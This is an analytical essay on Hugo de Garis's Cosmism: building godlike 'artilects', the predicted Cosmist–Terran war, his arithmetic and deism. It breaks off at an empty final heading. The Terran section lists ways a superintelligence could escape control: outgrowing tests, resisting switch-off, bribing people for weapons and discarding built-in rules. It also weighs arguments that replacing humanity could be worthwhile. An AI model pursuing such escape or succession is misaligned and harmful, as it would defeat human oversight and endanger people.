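# Hugo de Garis's Cosmism as a science-based religion of building gods

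## Who Hugo de Garis is and what he means by Cosmism

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, uses the word "Cosmism" for the view that humanity should build machines of godlike intelligence even though they might one day exterminate it. He calls such machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He expects the question of whether to build them to dominate the politics of the twenty-first century and lead to a war that kills billions of people. He also presents Cosmism as something close to a religion, one that a scientist could believe. He has never fully taken either side. In his online book *The Artilect War* (2001), he writes, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," but he later describes himself as, in public, a Terran, his word for an opponent of artilects.

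Hugo de Garis was born in Sydney in 1947. He studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, left Australia in his twenties, tutored mathematics in Cambridge, and then worked for years in the computer industry. He returned to university at forty and received a doctorate in artificial intelligence and artificial life in Brussels in 1991, according to George Mason University's Krasnow Institute. The next year he moved to Japan, where he came to head the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a telecommunications laboratory near Kyoto. In 2000 he moved to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that went bankrupt in June 2001, according to a 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*. He then went to Utah State University and later to Xiamen University in China, where in 2008 he was starting a four-year "China-Brain Project" with a budget of 3 million renminbi. He has since retired.

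De Garis's "brain building" started with evolving small neural networks. He encoded a network's connection strengths as a string of bits, generated a hundred such strings at random, and tested how well each network did a job such as making a pair of stick legs walk. He then bred from the best strings, with random changes, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. In 1992 an engineer told him about chips that a string of bits can rewire, and he realized that he could breed the networks in hardware, far faster than in simulation. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the resulting CAM-Brain Machine. It evolved a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and had room for some 64,000 modules, which people would then have to connect by hand.

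De Garis had announced a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The machine could handle 75 million, and in the online book he admits that "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off". In a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel admired the hardware but saw a limit in the method, because the user has to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs, and a task like learning to deal with other minds does not come with such a specification. So the forecasts about artilects rest on extrapolation from physics and from trends in chip-making, since nothing de Garis's own machines did supports them.

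### The artilect and the three camps

De Garis apparently coined the word "artilect", according to the *Artilect* entry on World Wide Words, a website about the English language. In *The Artilect War* he introduces it as shorthand for "godlike massively intelligent machine", and he measures how godlike a machine is in bit flips per second. His clearest calculation is in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ connections each, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second, giving a maximum of about 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and flipped it in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second) would manage about 10⁴⁰ flips a second, or 10²⁴ times the brain's figure. This is the "trillion trillion" in his slogans. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵².

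The exponents in his estimates vary from one text to the next, and he predicted storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such device was on the market by then. He concedes a larger gap himself, which is that the best supercomputers of 2008 were, by his estimate, already close to the brain's processing rate but still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience, equipped with molecular-scale tools, to supply the missing design.

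This raises the political question he calls "species dominance", which is whether human beings should remain the dominant species or build the machines that would replace them. He compares it to the question of who should own capital, which divided capitalists from communists. A Cosmist thinks humanity should build artilects, and accepts the risk that they will wipe out humanity. A Terran (from *terra*, the earth) thinks humanity should never build them, because that is the only way to keep the risk at zero. A Cyborg wants to become an artilect by adding components to their own brain.

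Cosmists accept the risk by definition, so de Garis has no name for someone who would build a vastly superior machine only if its makers could keep it obedient or friendly. *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which he wrote in May 1989, grants that engineers will build intelligent machines that remain docile, but does not count them as artilects. The machine that worries him experiments on its own structure, as evolution does. Its "moral circuits" may change along with everything else, and human beings would lack the intellect to foresee the result. This is an argument that makers could not be sure an artilect would stay docile, but his definition excludes docile machines even if the argument is wrong.

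De Garis added the Cyborgs later, as the 1989 paper has only two camps. The opening chapter of the online book gives them a few paragraphs, in which he calls it naïve to hope that merging with machines will avert the conflict, since that would work only if everyone changed at the same pace. He writes that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain, so a Terran would see anyone who added that much computing matter to their head as "an artilect in human disguise". The book's glossary leaves open whether Cyborgs are a third group or a kind of Cosmist. The 2008 paper gives them their own section and arguments, but de Garis still writes of "two (arguably three)" groups and still expects Terrans to treat Cyborgs as enemies.

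His reason for the name "Cosmist" also changed. In the 1989 paper, the name refers to where the machines will go, since artilects would hardly stay on "this provincial little planet" with some trillion trillion other stars to choose from. In 2001, he explains it by the Cosmists' perspective, in which the survival of one species on one planet matters very little when compared with billions of galaxies.

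The name "Cosmism" was used earlier for Russian Cosmism, which goes back to the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fyodorov. As Giulio Prisco recounts in the chapter *Knocking on Heaven's door*, Fyodorov held that God gave people science so that they could resurrect everyone who has ever died, and that they must settle space to make room for them all. His project was Christian and aimed to save every human being, whereas de Garis regards Christianity as a superstition and would risk all of humanity for the sake of a successor. De Garis does not credit the Russians where he explains the word. He derives it from "cosmos", lists it among the terms he coined, and leaves it unmarked in a glossary that puts an asterisk on borrowed terms.

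### When the word "religion" came in

De Garis had his two camps by May 1989, but he had not yet made a religion of either in the surviving paper from that month, *The 21st. Century Artilect*. The *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* printed it in 1990. In it he asks whether a world government that managed to ban the development of artilects should keep the ban forever, or whether one could argue that mankind has a "moral duty" to start the next major phase of evolution and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. He leaves the question open. He calls artilects "superbeings" and says humans would look to them as mice look to us, but he does not call them gods. The word "gods" appears only in the bibliography, in the title of Pamela McCorduck's chapter "Forging the Gods". He mostly calls the opponents of artilects "Terras" rather than "Terrans", his later term.

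A companion piece, *What If AI Succeeds?*, came out in *AI Magazine* in June 1989. In the abstract, de Garis predicts that computers will have as many artificial neurons as the brain within one human generation, and that researchers will know how to use them within two. He asks who or what is to be the dominant species, and calls for a world conference on the "artilect debate". In the abstract, he treats all this as a matter of politics and technology and uses no religious terms.

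For the 1990s the evidence is mostly second-hand. In August 1997 the programmer Hal Finney summarised a *Wired* interview with de Garis for a mailing list, under the heading *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. By then the Terrans had their present name. In Finney's summary, the Cosmists would flee into space to build their artilects, and the Terrans would go after them to destroy them. Finney contrasted this with the forecast of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines in space to leave the earth alone for some time. Finney does not mention religion, but his summary is only four short paragraphs and could easily have left it out. There is also some doubt about which interview he read, because a later version of the encyclopedia entry *Hugo de Garis* dates *Wired*'s "The Brain Builder", by Roderick Simpson, to 1 December 1997, after Finney's post.

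The first sign of a change is the word "godlike." According to Wikipedia, de Garis told the *New York Times Magazine* of 1 August 1999, "These machines are godlike." He did not yet use the word regularly: *Artilects & stuff*, a mailing-list post from the following month, quotes a statement in which he describes artilects as "zillions of times" more capable than people and a war over them as almost inevitable, but does not call them godlike. The word also describes only the machines' powers, and does not yet make a religion of the wish to build them.

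De Garis had taken that step by 26 February 2001, when Ray Kurzweil's website published his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* In it he writes that to the Cosmists building artilects "will be a religion (compatible with and based upon modern science)". His online book of the same year develops the idea at length. "Scientific Religion" is the second of its Cosmist arguments, "Scientist's Religion" has a glossary entry, and de Garis describes a refusal to build artilects as "deicide", the killing of gods. He also recalls being "deeply moved" on the day the idea of Cosmism as a scientific religion occurred to him, but he does not say when that was. He had tried to sell an earlier draft of the book some years before, so the idea may be older than the essay. His memory of the idea occurring to him suggests that he added it to a view he already held.

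De Garis also took a side during this period. He writes that for about ten years he set out both cases without choosing between them, until friends accused him of hypocrisy and he came down on the Cosmist side. In 1989 he wrote that "one" could argue for a duty to evolution, but by 2001 he was himself saying that it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built artilects. The religious language appears in work he wrote as a declared Cosmist. The argument from evolution does not depend on that language, since he had set it out at least a decade earlier. It is less clear how literally he means "religion". Within the same book he describes building artilects as "like a religion" and Cosmism as "a kind of religion", then simply "a religion to the Cosmists", and, in the chapter on his own life, "a new ideology".

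ETC, a small publisher in Palm Springs, released the printed edition of *The Artilect War* in 2005. Some religious readers encountered the book through a shortened quotation in Christianity Today, which made it sound more like preaching than it was. The magazine quoted de Garis as promising to show that "strong reasons exist to compel humanity to believe". In the online text of 2001, the sentence continues "in these astronomically large numbers", so he was asking readers to believe his arithmetic.

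In his 2008 paper, given at a conference on artificial general intelligence, de Garis reduces the religion to one numbered paragraph. He writes that most Cosmists regard traditional religions as superstitions but still feel religious impulses, which Cosmism could satisfy as a "scientist's religion" through "its awe, its grandeur, its energizing, its vision". The next paragraph adds that Cosmists will feel they are building gods. He had made both points before. He also repeats a call from his 1989 paper for a new branch of applied moral philosophy. He thought philosophers were still largely unaware of the issue, and suggests they study, for example, the rights of artilects relative to those of human beings.

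De Garis was still making the case in 2026. That June, the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with risks to human survival, posted *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a 90-minute interview with him by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The foundation's description mentions the Cosmists and the Terrans, the predicted war, and "godlike" intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than human minds, and it says de Garis "remains torn". It does not use the word "religion", but this is weak evidence that he has dropped the idea, because someone else wrote the summary. According to the foundation, he is impressed by the AI systems that now exist and treats them almost as intellectual companions. Much as he did in 1989, he doubts that humanity can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves.

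## The case for a religion that a scientist can accept

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis ranks the Cosmists' arguments by strength. The top three, which he calls the "big picture", "scientific religion" and "building artilect gods" arguments, make up his religious case and overlap so much that they read better as one. He argues that traditional religions conflict with science, yet people, including scientists, still have religious needs. The size of the universe stirs the awe that religions used to stir. An artilect would deserve that awe and, unlike the older gods, it could be built.

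### From the religious impulse to the artilect

De Garis spends little time on the conflict between religion and science. He lists souls, virgin births, miracles, resurrections and a world made in 4004 BC, and dismisses them as "prescientific superstitions". Most of these are claims about things that happened, and a scientist can reject them for lack of evidence. The list has less force against a religion that makes no such claims. In *Götterdämmerung*, Bill Hibbard (2001) agrees that people stopped believing in the Norse gods once they began to understand nature. But he thinks religious belief still has a place outside scientific knowledge, because science does not explain why anything exists. So a scientist looking for a religion could perhaps find one without becoming a Cosmist. But de Garis needs only the weaker claim that he and scientists like him cannot believe in existing religions.

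He then argues that people still need religion after they stop believing its claims. He has read that the world has 5,000 to 10,000 cultures and that virtually all of them have invented gods. He admits that the contradictions among their beliefs support the atheist's case, but he thinks such a widespread habit must come from a real need. He feels this need himself. When he wrote the book, he was in his fifties, his wife had died about a year earlier, and many of his friends were dying. He says he understands why some men become monks, although he thinks they waste their lives on fictions.

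De Garis considers immortality as an answer to the fear of death. He regards ageing as a program in human DNA that biologists could rewrite, probably within a century. If he could make himself immortal, he would also want more intelligence, perhaps ten per cent more so that he could follow string theory with less effort. He then sees no reason to stop at ten per cent, or even at a factor of a million. But a machine with 10⁴⁰ components would so overwhelm his original mind that his old self would in a sense die. He concludes that he might as well build the artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

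This is how de Garis gets from wanting to be a god to wanting to build one. He adds that the old self would die if the change were quick, so a Cyborg could reply that a slow enough change would preserve it. The move also gives up the life after death that older religions promise, because the Cosmist who builds an artilect still dies. Instead, de Garis wants to leave behind something that lasts. He thinks the same wish drove the pharaohs, and writes, "An artilect would be a magnificent pyramid."

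The awe comes from astronomy. Our galaxy has some 200 billion stars, there are billions of galaxies, and a human life lasts about 75 years. De Garis calls the response to these facts "space consciousness." He defines it in the main text as an awareness of how huge the universe is and how insignificant human lives are in comparison, and in the glossary as an "emotionally overwhelming feeling" that produces such an awareness. He gets some of it from glossy astronomy books and science fiction films, and he expected much more from three-dimensional images, which he thought would affect people more deeply than the first photographs of the earth from space.

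To show what he means, de Garis imagines a viewer that fills a living room with an image of the Andromeda galaxy and plays hypnotic music. The owner asks it to zoom in. The mist turns into separate stars, and one star grows until it lights the room. The viewer then shows a gas giant, followed by a blue planet with oceans, which the owner is disappointed to recognize as the earth. (The earth is not actually in Andromeda, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The zoom continues to a city, a park, a couple having a picnic, the palm of the man's hand, his cells, his DNA, an atom, a nucleus and finally a quark, where the image freezes because human knowledge goes no further.

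De Garis says he took the idea from a book called *Powers of Ten*, in which each picture is ten times closer than the one before. Human beings are near the middle of this range of sizes, measured in orders of magnitude. Their brains evolved to deal with things of roughly their own size, so they miss most of what exists. An artilect could attach scientific instruments to its body and explore the very small directly, and with enough time and intelligence it might explore the very large as well. This is a better reason for wanting artilects than the usual remarks about how small people are, because it is based on something artilects could do and people cannot.

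De Garis's "big picture" argument also holds that people die too soon and cannot easily leave the earth, whereas an artilect could be immortal and spend billions of years finding out how the universe works. It could turn asteroids into computing material, evolve new parts of itself, and use other parts to test them. De Garis calls it "an object of worship to someone like me who builds brains for a living". These are reasons to admire an artilect's power and knowledge, but he does not claim that it would be good, which many believers would consider the main reason to worship a god.

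De Garis's last point is that the artilect is "buildable". He did not expect to see an advanced one in his lifetime, but he writes, "I can hope to be the dream's prophet." Ray Kurzweil expresses a similar thought at the end of the film *Transcendent Man*, where, according to the futurist blog dw2blog, he answers the question of whether God exists with "not yet". De Garis also wants Cosmism to give its followers a shared sense of purpose, as Islam gave the Arabs in the seventh century. He thinks it could direct people's lives in the same way, though he expects that sense of purpose to contribute to a war as well.

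In its strongest form, the case requires a Cosmist to believe only that a certain kind of machine is possible and worth making, not that a god already exists. This gives Cosmism an advantage over a creed full of miracles, if the machine would be as godlike as de Garis says.

### The arithmetic of "godlike"

His main evidence for this is a longer version of the calculation he later gave in the 2008 paper. The brain performs the same 10¹⁶ bit flips a second, but the artilect has 10⁴⁰ atoms, each performing 10¹⁵ flips a second, for a total of 10⁵⁵. Over a life of eighty years, or about 2.5 billion seconds, a brain performs roughly 10²⁵ flips. The artilect could therefore process the equivalent of 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 10³⁰, or a million trillion trillion, human lives every second.

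De Garis's arithmetic is nearly right, though the artilect's rate is 10³⁹ times the brain's and he writes 10⁴⁰. His inputs are less consistent. In his February 2001 essay, he gives an asteroid 10³⁶ atoms, which would yield 10⁵¹ flips a second, but he still states the total as 10⁵⁵. In the 2008 paper, he gives the hand-held machine's factor as 10²⁴ in a heading but as 10³⁶, the factor for an asteroid-sized machine, in the text below. These errors matter little to the argument, because a factor of 10²⁴ would be plenty if speed were what made a god.

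The meaning of "lives per second" is harder to pin down. At the density of ordinary rock, 10⁴⁰ atoms make a body about six kilometres across. Light takes about 20 microseconds to cross it, and each atom could flip 20 billion times in that period. Distant parts of the machine would therefore have to work largely independently, so the figure better describes an enormous number of separate computations than one very fast train of thought.

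De Garis makes a similar estimate for knowledge. He supposes that ten billion people double human knowledge every ten years, using about 10³⁵ flips. An artilect could then do the same work 10²⁰ times a second. But this counts only the thinking, and much of science is waiting for experiments. A faster brain does not make a cell divide or a planet orbit any sooner. He also says that quantum computing would make all these numbers far too small, because N quantum bits can represent 2ᴺ states at once. But a measurement returns only one result, so quantum computers gain that kind of advantage only on certain problems.

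De Garis based his forecast of one bit per atom on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil also expected chips to approach the atomic scale, with transistors only a few atoms wide within about twelve years, but he thought flat chips would then run out of room. In 2017, IBM researchers wrote a bit to a single holmium atom and read it back, using a laboratory microscope at a temperature near absolute zero. Hard disks at the time used about 100,000 atoms for each bit. De Garis was right that one atom can hold a bit, and right about the date if a laboratory demonstration counts. But he needed an apple-sized object with a trillion trillion such atoms.

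Well before his 2008 remark about supercomputers, de Garis had conceded that raw speed is not intelligence. In the February 2001 essay, he treats speed and size as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. In the book, he says that colleagues had accused him of overlooking this, and he answers them with what he calls an existence proof. He argues that evolution has already shown that molecules can be assembled into intelligent, conscious beings, and that engineers can copy nature until they understand it. Neuroscientists might then find out what made Einstein's brain better than most, and brain builders could take those differences further.

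This is a good answer to someone who thinks that no machine could match a person, but it gives much less support to the claim about trillions of trillions. Human brains show that matter can be as intelligent as a human being, but not that intelligence keeps rising with the number of parts, let alone in proportion to it. The factor of 10³⁹ compares two processing speeds, and de Garis has no comparable figure for intelligence.

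### What "compatible with science" means

De Garis often says that Cosmism is compatible with science, but he uses the phrase loosely. It could mean that a belief contradicts no known law of nature or, more strongly, that evidence supports it. The strongest claim would be that people can work out what to aim for from the facts alone.

De Garis's case is strongest on the laws of nature. An artilect would be a physical machine that needs no souls or miracles. He also saw that heat is a serious physical obstacle. Computers give off heat when they erase information, and a solid block of atom-sized circuits that worked in the ordinary way would get so hot that it exploded. His answer is reversible computing, in which each logic gate has as many outputs as inputs, so no information disappears. The machine works out an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting point. De Garis concludes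 that such circuits would generate no heat and could grow to almost any size. This is too optimistic, since copying the answer may generate a little heat, as he admits, and in most designs the heat falls towards zero only as the machine slows down. Even so, no known physical law rules out a machine that thinks much faster than a brain, and Cosmism depends on little more than that.

The evidence that anyone will build an artilect is thinner than the evidence that one is possible, and de Garis tends to treat the two questions as one. He writes that if there is no theoretical reason why very large quantum computers are impossible, science will usually find a way to make them. But physics permits many things that nobody ever builds. Moore's law and the example of the human brain make it reasonable to expect intelligent machines, but his case for godlike ones rests only on extrapolation.

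In his glossary, de Garis also holds traditional religions to a higher standard, faulting them as incompatible with the scientific practice of testing hypotheses. He thinks it "almost certain" that other civilizations have already built artilects, but this belief does badly by the same standard. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of extraterrestrials if they exist, and de Garis replies that they may be all around us and we may be too stupid to notice. A believer in angels could give the same reply, and no observation could count against it.

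The scientific facts do not establish that humanity should build artilects either. De Garis recognises the problem, since he ends his chapter on technology with the reminder "Can does not imply ought". Yet in his "big picture" argument, he infers from the size of the universe that human beings are unimportant, and from there that artilects are important. Astronomers have measured the size, but they have not discovered that big things matter more than small ones. De Garis says the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity died out, but by the same reasoning it would not care whether anyone built artilects.

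De Garis brings his own awe to the scientific facts, and that awe has to supply the purpose that the facts don't. This is not a particular fault of Cosmism, because nobody can derive a purpose in life from the laws of physics alone. Someone who already values knowledge above almost everything else might well learn from science that building an artilect is the best way to get more of it. De Garis also guesses that Cosmists will tend to have higher IQs, because they will be better educated and more aware of what science teaches about the cosmos. But a Terran can know just as much about galaxies, feel just as much awe, and still care more about people, so the disagreement need not come from a difference in scientific knowledge.

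### A designer for our own universe

*From cosmism to deism* (de Garis, 2011), published on KurzweilAI.net on 18 January 2011, extends the discussion from gods that people might build to a god who might have built the universe. The physicist Alan Guth had already worked out a mathematical model for creating a "baby universe". De Garis argues that if a human being can model this, an artilect might actually do it. The universe is 13.7 billion years old and the sun only about 5 billion, so older civilizations elsewhere have had plenty of time to build artilects. By the same reasoning, an artilect in another universe may have designed ours. That would make it a deity, which he defines as a being that created the universe.

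De Garis had already suggested in the 2001 book that our universe might be "the toy of an advanced artilect", and had asked how anyone could verify this. Air & Space's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* describes a similar idea from the cosmologist Edward Harrison, who thought intelligent beings might want to make a universe to prove that they know how, to produce one that suits intelligence better, and perhaps to move into it. De Garis has remained interested in such questions, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists simulation theory, the idea that our world is someone else's computation, among the topics of his 2026 interview.

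Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Further Inspiration on Designer Universes*, endorses a stronger version of the argument, that if we ever create many universes, we almost certainly live in a designed one already. If designed universes greatly outnumber the others, a typical observer probably lives in one. De Garis mostly claims only that artilects make a designer "more plausible", although at one point he adds "if not inevitable". Both versions rest on a big assumption, because nobody has yet built an artilect, let alone a universe.

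De Garis offers two further arguments for a designer. The first, the strong anthropic principle, is that matter and life could not exist if certain physical constants were even slightly different, so perhaps someone chose them. He acknowledges two alternatives. There may be vast numbers of universes, in which case we would naturally find ourselves in a habitable one, or only one consistent set of laws may be possible. But he does not show that a designer is a better explanation than either. The second argument, which he calls the "mathematical principle", is that the laws of physics are so deeply mathematical that a mathematician seems to have designed them. He notes that, oddly, mathematics would then be more fundamental than the deity.

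De Garis still rejects traditional religions. He calls belief in a creator "deism" and belief in a creator who also cares about individual human beings "theism", and he finds theism "ridiculous". His main evidence is that political violence killed 200 to 300 million people in the twentieth century, millions of whom presumably trusted a god to look after them. He adds that human beings have existed for only about a thousandth of one per cent of the universe's history, which would be strange if they were its purpose. These are old objections, and he does not discuss theologians' replies. A religious critic, in The American Culture's *When men fabricate new gods, will those gods invent new universes?*, finds it contradictory to call the universe meaningless and indifferent and then allow it a designer. The two claims are consistent if the designer is also indifferent.

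The harder objection comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. As de Garis reports it, any deity that could create our universe would have to be at least as complex as the universe, so it would need an explanation just as much, as would whatever made it. De Garis accepts that the deity would have to be this complex, but he does not think the endless series of questions is a reason to give up. Physicists went from molecules to atoms, nuclei, quarks and perhaps strings, and were delighted each time to find a new layer. He thinks they should welcome a deity in the same spirit. He proposes a "hyper-physics" that would study a whole tree of universes, each made inside an earlier one.

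The comparison shows that an explanation can be worth having even when it leaves something else unexplained. But while physicists could study atoms and quarks through experiments, de Garis himself asks how humans could ever learn about universes with different laws. He expects artilects would have to do most of the research.

De Garis's own scenario offers a better reply to Dawkins. A creator artilect would come from creatures that had evolved step by step, which is the kind of explanation for complexity that Dawkins accepts. According to dw2blog, the writer Giulio Prisco even finds some support for such godlike beings in a 2011 interview with Dawkins. But the chain of creators must either go back forever or begin with a universe that nobody designed and in which life could evolve. If one such universe could exist without a designer, ours might not need one either.

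De Garis admits that the origin of the first deity "remains as mysterious as ever". The American Culture argues that this is where theologians long ago posited a first, uncaused cause. The problem also resembles the question Hibbard left to religion, why anything exists at all. De Garis can only hope that an artilect might one day give a sensible answer.

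## Killing a god or risking humanity

The religious case gives scientists reasons to want an artilect, but no one else a reason to risk their life for one. In the opening chapter of *The Artilect War*, de Garis imagines Terrans and Cosmists accusing each other of enormous crimes. Terrans call a Cosmist a "speciecidal monster", someone prepared to see the human species killed. Cosmists call Terrans "deicidal monsters" because, in their view, refusing to build artilects means refusing to build gods, which de Garis calls a kind of "deicide".

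Cosmists accept a risk that machines will kill everyone, which may be monstrously reckless but is not the same as killing everyone. Terrans want to stop gods from being built, which is not killing a god, because none exists yet. In de Garis's scenario, Terrans and Cosmists do deliberately kill each other.

De Garis's glossary distinguishes two kinds of war. In a "species dominance war", artilects fight the species that made them, and he thinks humans would have no chance of winning. In an "artilect war", humans fight each other over whether to build artilects. He thinks an artilect war is almost certain and calls its death toll "gigadeath". The dilemma is sometimes described as a choice between deicide and "gigacide", the killing of billions, but "gigacide" does not appear in his opening chapter, his chapters on the Terrans and the war, or his glossary. The term also obscures the Terrans'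 accusation that the Cosmists are risking the whole species, because both sides would share the blame for a war.

### The Terran case

De Garis gives the Terrans a chapter and argues for them with some conviction, although he admits that he chose the two names to favour the Cosmists. The Terrans' best argument comes from his own laboratory. When de Garis evolved a neural network, he usually did not try to find out how it worked. This makes the method powerful, because a network can become more complicated than anything an engineer could design, and he sees no other way to arrange as many connections as a brain has. But it also means that engineers cannot predict what an evolved machine will do, even though they can watch it. If artilects go on evolving new parts for themselves at electronic speeds, even they may not understand their own behaviour.

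Engineers now train large language models by adjusting connections a little at a time instead of breeding from random variations. They still cannot reliably predict what a model will do from its connections, so this part of the Terran case does not depend on de Garis's method.

A Cosmist could offer to test each machine in the factory. The Terrans answer that a machine as intelligent as a person might be dangerous during the test, and might improve itself beyond anyone's control before the test ended. De Garis is just as doubtful about the safeguards his readers suggested. People could not easily switch off an intelligence that ran on a network they needed for their livelihoods. A machine without weapons could bribe someone to provide them, perhaps with a cure for cancer. Built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, might not survive the next round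 of random changes. The Terrans conclude that nobody can quantify the danger, and that it stays at zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect.

Zero risk is a very strict standard. People accept small risks of disaster for large enough benefits, and a ban has risks of its own. In de Garis's scenario, humanity fights a war to avoid extinction and kills itself off "or almost", so the Terrans hardly achieve safety.

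The Terrans' complaint about consent is harder to answer. Under the heading "Cosmist inconsideration", de Garis has them protest that the Cosmists are gambling with billions of lives besides their own. In his 1989 paper, he had suggested that the Cosmists might move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and suffer the consequences, though he saw that the artilects might come back. By 2001 his Terrans reject the idea because no distance would be great enough. The objection applies as long as the Cosmists' project poses a serious risk to everyone else, even if the artilects were as wonderful as de Garis hopes.

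But de Garis also writes in the 2008 paper that the Terrans would prefer to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, and that they would have to strike before the artilects exist, since afterward it would be too late. He compares this to shooting a burglar who has started to kill your family. Unlike the burglar, a Cosmist researcher has not started killing anyone, and the Terrans admit that no one can tell how likely the disaster is. Their argument supports the inspections and prison sentences they also threaten much better than it supports a massacre.

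### Whether failing to create a god is a crime

"Deicide" is more than a figure of speech only if it is wrong to leave a valuable being uncreated. De Garis was already close to this idea in 1989, when he asked about a cosmic "crime". Nobody suffers from such a crime, because an artilect that never exists doesn't miss anything. The charge makes sense only if it counts as a loss when value that could have existed doesn't.

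Philosophers who write about human extinction disagree on the same point. Some hold that extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involved, so they would see nothing bad in humanity dying out because everyone freely decided not to have children. Jan Narveson's version of utilitarianism leads to this view. Others count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", language very similar to de Garis's about artilects. The idea behind deicide is therefore respectable, even if the word exaggerates it.

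Counting unrealised value does not obviously favour the Cosmists, because the human future would count too, and artilects that exterminated humanity would destroy it. Some philosophers who give great weight to the far future estimate that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ people, most of them living in computer simulations. That number is as speculative as any of de Garis's, but a Cosmist who counts unbuilt gods as a loss has no good reason to leave those people out.

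De Garis uses a story to argue that not building artilects would be a loss. An alien with godlike technology visits the earth three billion years ago and finds only bacteria. It alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled creatures, which means there will never be any plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether this is a tragedy, but adds that the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria", since those creatures ate them in vast numbers. In his analogy, humans are now in the position of the bacteria, and artilects may produce something as far beyond Beethoven's Ninth as the symphony is beyond anything a microbe can do.

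Most people would probably agree that a world that only ever contained bacteria would be a poorer one, so the story works to that extent. But bacteria can't make plans, feel fear or care about their descendants, so the story leaves out most of what worries the Terrans. Bacteria also survived the evolution of more complex life, and they still vastly outnumber everything else alive. Listeners can hardly be neutral about the story, because the alien would have prevented them from existing.

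The two cases also differ in who makes the choice. The alien interferes with a process that would have continued without it, while a species that declines to build its own replacement is deciding about its own future. De Garis could reply that a Terran world government would interfere with the Cosmists much as the alien does with the bacteria, and he would have a point. A larger problem for him is that he thinks humans are too stupid to recognise the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven. People know the symphony is worth having because they can hear it, but he is asking them to risk their lives for something whose value, by his own account, they could never judge.

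### What an artilect is worth

De Garis avoids this by giving the artilect a value in advance. In the book, he writes that to a Cosmist one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, or 10²⁴. In his February 2001 essay, he raises the figure to a trillion trillion trillion, or 10³⁶. He puts "worth" in quotation marks both times, but the figures affect what his Cosmists are prepared to do.

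He does not do the sum himself, but it is a short one. Suppose that an attempt to build one artilect is certain to kill 10¹⁰ people, which is more than are alive today, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. The expected gain is *p* × 10²⁴ in units of one human being, and the loss is 10¹⁰. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if

*p* > 10¹⁰ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴,

or one chance in a hundred trillion. With the figure from the essay, one chance in a hundred trillion trillion would be enough. Almost any project could meet that standard, including many that no sensible person would call an attempt to build an artilect.

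The conclusion depends on how much an artilect is assumed to be worth. If it were worth a million people, even certain success would not justify the deaths, because the loss would still be ten thousand times the gain. If it were worth 10²⁴ people, the probability of success would hardly matter, but the calculation is no use to anyone who rejects that figure. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however small the chance, and critics have long replied that a large enough promised reward could justify anything.

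De Garis never derives the 10²⁴, but it is also the factor by which he thinks a hand-held artilect would outpace a human brain in bit flips. If that is the source, he is treating processing speed as a measure of moral value. He estimates that a cubic millimetre of atom-scale circuitry, injected into someone's head, would raise their processing rate to billions of trillions of times the human level. By the same rule, that person would matter a hundred billion times more than the rest of humanity, though few people think a quick mind makes someone's life even twice as valuable.

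It is unclear how much of this de Garis believes himself. In the essay, he says in his own voice that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than never seeing the birth of the artilects, though he grants that this "sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms". In the online version of the book from the same year, he attributes the idea of trading a billion lives for one artilect to future Cosmist leaders, whom he calls ruthless and "cold hearted", and he insists that he is not one of them.

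The view has defenders today who put it more carefully. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, hopes for a "worthy successor" to humanity. In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines this as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity and that "subsequently" has more moral value. Unlike de Garis's Cosmists, he requires the successor to be worthy, and when Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), they discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. But "subsequently" suggests that the moral value somehow follows from the abilities, a step de Garis also takes without an argument.

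Faggella has organised a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences for people who share his hope. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

A Terran need not accept the terms of the argument. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that people may defend their own survival without first proving that it is "objectively" best. A commenter objects that the founders of AI companies could use the same argument to defend their businesses. The objection shows that this permission needs limits, and an obvious one is that it covers defending your own life but not a project that might end everyone else's.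 A Cosmist would presumably answer that this is mere prejudice in favour of one's own species. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recalls a 2015 quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made that accusation by calling Elon Musk a "specieist", and Musk said that he was indeed pro-human.

### Religious energy and the forecast of war

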